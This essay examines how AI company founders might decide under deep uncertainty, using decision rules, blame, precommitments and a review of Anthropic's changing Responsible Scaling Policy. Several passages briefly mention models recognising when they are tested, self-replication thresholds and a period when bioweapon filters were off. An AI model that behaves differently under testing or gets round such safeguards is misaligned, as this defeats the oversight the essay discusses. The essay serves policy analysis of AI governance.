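### When informed people cannot agree on the odds

Decisions involve deep uncertainty when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. The founders of a new AI company face this uncertainty when they ask whether adding a careful competitor would make the world safer, since there is no record of how often that has worked.

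In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes this kind of ignorance from a more harmless one. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. That can change which children they conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. One of them might be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking past her could also lead to such a dictator, and you have no reason to think that outcome more likely in one case than in the other. These possibilities cancel out when you compare the expected value of helping with that of walking on.

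Greaves contrasts this with donating to a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are too different to cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. It arises when people have some reason to think one option would have much better long-term effects, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to compare the reasons.

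The founders' decision seems to fit this description. A careful company might spread good safety practices or speed up the race, and the evidence for these two effects is not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, the problem also affects everyday acts such as helping an old lady across the road, and the founders have less reason to think their predicament is special.

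One response is for the founders to admit that they don't have an exact probability and use a range. They could say that the chance their company will help is between 30 and 60 percent, rather than 45 percent, and work out which choice would be best at each probability in that range. If the same choice is best throughout, they don't need a more precise estimate. Otherwise, they need a further rule for deciding.

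Greaves compares three rules for choosing under a range of probabilities. A permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. A strict rule forbids an option if some alternative is better on at least one of them. Under the third rule, if an option is best on some of the probabilities but not on others, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. She thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, since under the permissive rule people could just pick an option and relax.

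But she is not sure that the discomfort is justified. Governments deciding whether to go to war and people deciding whether to have children also have strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most people learn to live with that. Perhaps the founders should act on the probability that seems best to them, but they would then be deciding for everyone else as well.

### One decision under three rules

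An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can depend on the rule. Suppose that a careful new company would either make the whole industry safer or speed up the race and bring disaster. Building is worth 100 in the first case and 0 in the second. Abstaining is worth 30 in the first case, because the industry would lack a careful company, and 50 in the second.

| | A careful builder helps | An extra builder speeds disaster | Worst result | Largest regret |
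|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Abstain | 30 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

Let q be the probability that a careful builder helps. The expected value of building is 100q, and the expected value of abstaining is 30q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 20q. Building is therefore better when q is above about 0.42.

Founders who don't trust any value of q could choose the option with the best worst result. They would abstain, because the worst result is then 30 instead of 0. Or they could minimise their largest regret, where "regret" means only how far an option falls short of the best one available. By this rule they should build, because building falls short by 50 if an extra builder speeds disaster, while abstaining falls short by 70 if a careful builder would have helped.

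If they can say only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.6, expected value gives no single answer. Abstaining has the higher expected value at 0.3 (44 to 30), but building does at 0.6 (60 to 38). Greaves's permissive rule would then allow both options, and her strict rule would forbid both.

Founders can therefore find a respectable rule to support whichever choice they already prefer, building or staying out. Anyone who reports what a rule recommends should also explain why they chose that rule, preferably before they work out its answer. The scores should be questioned too. If disaster scores below −20 rather than 0, the regret rule favours abstaining instead of building. If it scores −1,000, expected value favours building only when q is above about 0.94. If the disaster is human extinction, 0 is far too mild a score when abstaining scores 50 at best.

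The table also leaves out anything like Jill's drug A. Suppose the founders could instead start a company that only tests other companies' systems. This option would be worth 70 if a careful builder would have helped and 45 if an extra builder would have hastened disaster. It is never the best option in hindsight, but its worst result is 45 and its largest regret is only 30. It also has the highest expected value when q is between about 0.11 and 0.6, so all three rules favour it in that range. These numbers favour the compromise, and a real one might turn out to be worse than both alternatives. Still, founders who say they had to choose between building and doing nothing should be able to show that they looked for other options.

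Two other omissions matter more. First, each number adds up gains and losses for everyone, so it does not show who bears the risk or whether they agreed to it. Someone who thinks nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent would object to building however high q was. Mason suggests that choosing the option whose worst result is least bad may be morally more appropriate than maximising expected value when risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. An AI catastrophe could harm everyone, including people who would get no share of the profits from a success.

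Second, the table treats the decision as one made only once. Founders who wait can still build later, but they cannot undo a catastrophe if they build and cause one. Suppose q is 0.5, and a year of research would reveal for certain whether a careful builder would help. Founders who waited for the answer and then built or abstained accordingly would have an expected result of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, compared with 50 for building at once and 40 for never building. They should therefore wait unless the delay would lower the expected result by more than 25. In practice, research rarely settles such questions completely, and rivals increase the loss from delay. Still, the chance to learn more before deciding may be the best reason to wait, and a builder who compares only building now with never building overlooks it.

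### Whether to count one's own future blame

Builders might also think about how people will judge them. Nagel observed that people can say before a gamble what they will think of it if it succeeds and if it fails. An engineer could imagine explaining to an inquiry, after a disaster, why she signed off on the final tests. Imagining this may affect her more than a probability in a spreadsheet would.

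Carlsmith describes a related experience from his years at Open Philanthropy. At dinner with colleagues who awarded global health grants, he noticed how heavily their decisions weighed on them, because particular children would live or die as a result. His own work concerned risks to all of humanity, and he found it easy to lose emotional contact with stakes that large. Thinking about the children, rather than about anyone blaming him, made him realize this.

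The main objection to counting blame against a choice is that it gives the builder's reputation or conscience weight on top of the harm to other people. In the example, suppose the founders subtract 20 from the value of building if it leads to disaster, because they would be blamed. Building then looks better only when q is above 0.5. Founders who put q at 0.45 would stay out to avoid blame, although by their own estimate the world would do better if they built, by 45 to 41.

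Blame also falls mostly on people who act, even though refusing to act can end badly too. People who cause a disaster can expect an inquiry, but hardly anyone will investigate a decision not to found a company or a safety researcher's decision to turn down a job. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community used to be too wary of safety work that might also speed up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides. If the founders also subtracted 20 for abstaining in the case where a careful company would have helped, the threshold would fall back to about 0.44, close to where it started. So counting blame does much less damage if people also hold themselves accountable for what they fail to do.

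A further difficulty arises if the founders care about deserving blame, not just receiving it. On most views about moral luck, they would deserve blame for a disaster only if taking the risk was wrong in the first place. They would have to decide whether it was wrong before they could know whether they would deserve any blame, so the prospect of blame cannot turn an acceptable choice into a wrong one.

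If a founder would be embarrassed to give her reasons to the relatives of people her system had killed, her embarrassment may be a sign that the reasons are bad, and she should look at them again. Rosebury thinks that people should be more suspicious of their own excuses than a fair observer would be, because they have an interest in believing them. He also thinks that people should allow for human fallibility while they are deciding, rather than plead it in their own defence afterwards.

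### Records and conditions set in advance

Builders can allow for their own fallibility by writing down what they think before they know the outcome. Rosebury quotes the philosopher George Berkeley, who argued in 1713 that even the best people go wrong when they judge each case separately, because they judge poorly or don't know the circumstances, and that they do better if they follow a rule. A company about to release a profitable model has particular reason to distrust its judgment at that moment.

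A useful record would be dated and would list the options the builders considered, their estimates of the risk, the strongest objections and what they did about them. If the two identical laboratories had kept such records, the records would match, and anyone who wanted to condemn one laboratory and honour the other would have to explain why. The record could also show that a decision was reckless even though it turned out well.

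Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic is a record of this kind for one person's decision. He published his doubts before he started work, so nobody will need to reconstruct them from memory. He wrote that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave, but he named few findings that would show this. One was the job keeping him from writing publicly as much and as freely as he wanted, which he would see as a strong reason to leave. He named nothing so specific for the larger question, and a reader asked him what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race.

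Founders who believe that rivals will copy their precautions could say which precautions they mean and set a date. They might write that they would consider their reason for starting the company refuted if no major rival had adopted independent testing within two years, or if the time between major releases had halved. Either could become clear well before a disaster. Rotblat had a condition of this sort, and he left Los Alamos when it was met.

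Outside reviewers can help if they see the evidence before anyone knows the result, because the result cannot then influence their judgment. Reviewers who visited both laboratories before training began would have had the same grounds for approving or objecting at each. Outside reviewers also have less reason than the builders to hope the answer is yes, provided their income does not depend on the company.

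Conditions for stopping are harder to agree on, because stopping may cost a great deal of money. Saunders worked at OpenAI while it drafted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dealing with dangerous models. He says the first draft defined a "Critical" level of risk but did not say whether OpenAI would release a model that reached it. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could do AI research entirely by itself and might set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release such a model.

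Most people could probably imagine one, which is a reason to set the condition early. When a company has just built such a model, its staff will very easily think of reasons to release it. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing models at the two highest levels of risk unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive would still make the main decision about whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the internal advisory group.

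### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required some of these practices since the company rewrote it in February. The version that took effect in July requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers Anthropic considered, its test results and the precautions it took. It must also explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. If Anthropic argues in part that competitors would pose the same dangers anyway, it has to describe those competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. The policy does not require the company to state probabilities.

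The reports have already revealed some awkward facts. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. For 11 months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off in conversations with contractors. The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The policy requires Anthropic to report important departures from the precautions it has described.

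Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists ways its argument for safety could be wrong. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. These admissions are useful because a later inquiry could ask what Anthropic did to check for each problem.

Another part of the policy asks for goals that outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one from February 2026. The company said that by 1 January 2027 its own methods for finding ways around its weapons filters would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It compared an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September, and on 6 October it declared that it had met the goal. This is a much better record than a general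 promise to improve security, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

The policy also directs Anthropic to review some past decisions to use models internally and assess whether they still look reasonable given what it has since learned. Because of hindsight bias, the company should judge this separately from whether a model proved more dangerous than anyone had thought.

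Outside review is weaker than it could be. The policy makes a full review compulsory only if a report covers models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also ask for one. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism. But Anthropic gives them the report at about the same time as its board and asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and that it may later require this.

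Outsiders can add to a company's own assessment of risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the findings.

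This is a serious disagreement between people who had seen much of the same evidence, and they recorded it before any disaster could influence their views. But METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerns, so it could improve Anthropic's next decision about such models but not the earlier ones. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

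### Conditions that changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. The policy's list of changes shows what happened to the conditions the company set for itself.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and used it as a prompt for more testing. |
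| March 2025 | It dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level of danger by the time it had built models at the current one. |
| May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. |
| February 2026 | It replaced its general commitment to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. |
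| July 2026 | It specified that its threshold for automated AI research would not count as crossed merely because AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, if the overall pace was steady or slowing. |

Anthropic gives reasons for these changes, and some are good. In 2024, for example, it also extended the interval between full assessments because teams had been putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But every change in the table loosened or removed a condition.

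The most important change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case.

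Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do useful safety research. It wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's promises about safety are worth anything.

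That conclusion goes too far, since the company still publishes its risks and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Its six-week training delay this winter suggests that it sometimes will pause. But the new conditions do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Protecting against competitive pressure is one of the main purposes of such commitments, and a commitment that lapses under competition gives little of that protection.

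Before the 2026 rewrite, Carlsmith thought that Anthropic's earlier revisions might well have been reasonable. He still took them as a sign that the world cannot rely on voluntary policies to keep companies safe, even when companies follow their own procedures for changing those policies. Forbidding all changes would not be sensible either, because some thresholds will turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that stuck to them out of pride would also be judging badly.

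It is hard to tell whether a changed rule is a correction or an excuse, though the timing is some evidence. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR later assessed. This does not show that the company moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The revision addressed a real question about what the threshold was meant to detect, and Anthropic announced it openly. But outsiders would find such changes easier to trust if the company reported how its models scored under both the old wording and the new. It could also wait until after its next major model to apply any looser condition, so that it could not relax a rule for a model that was about to break it.

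Conditions written into law would be harder to change. A company could still lobby to weaken laws like the ones Amodei has proposed, but it would need to persuade people who do not own its shares.
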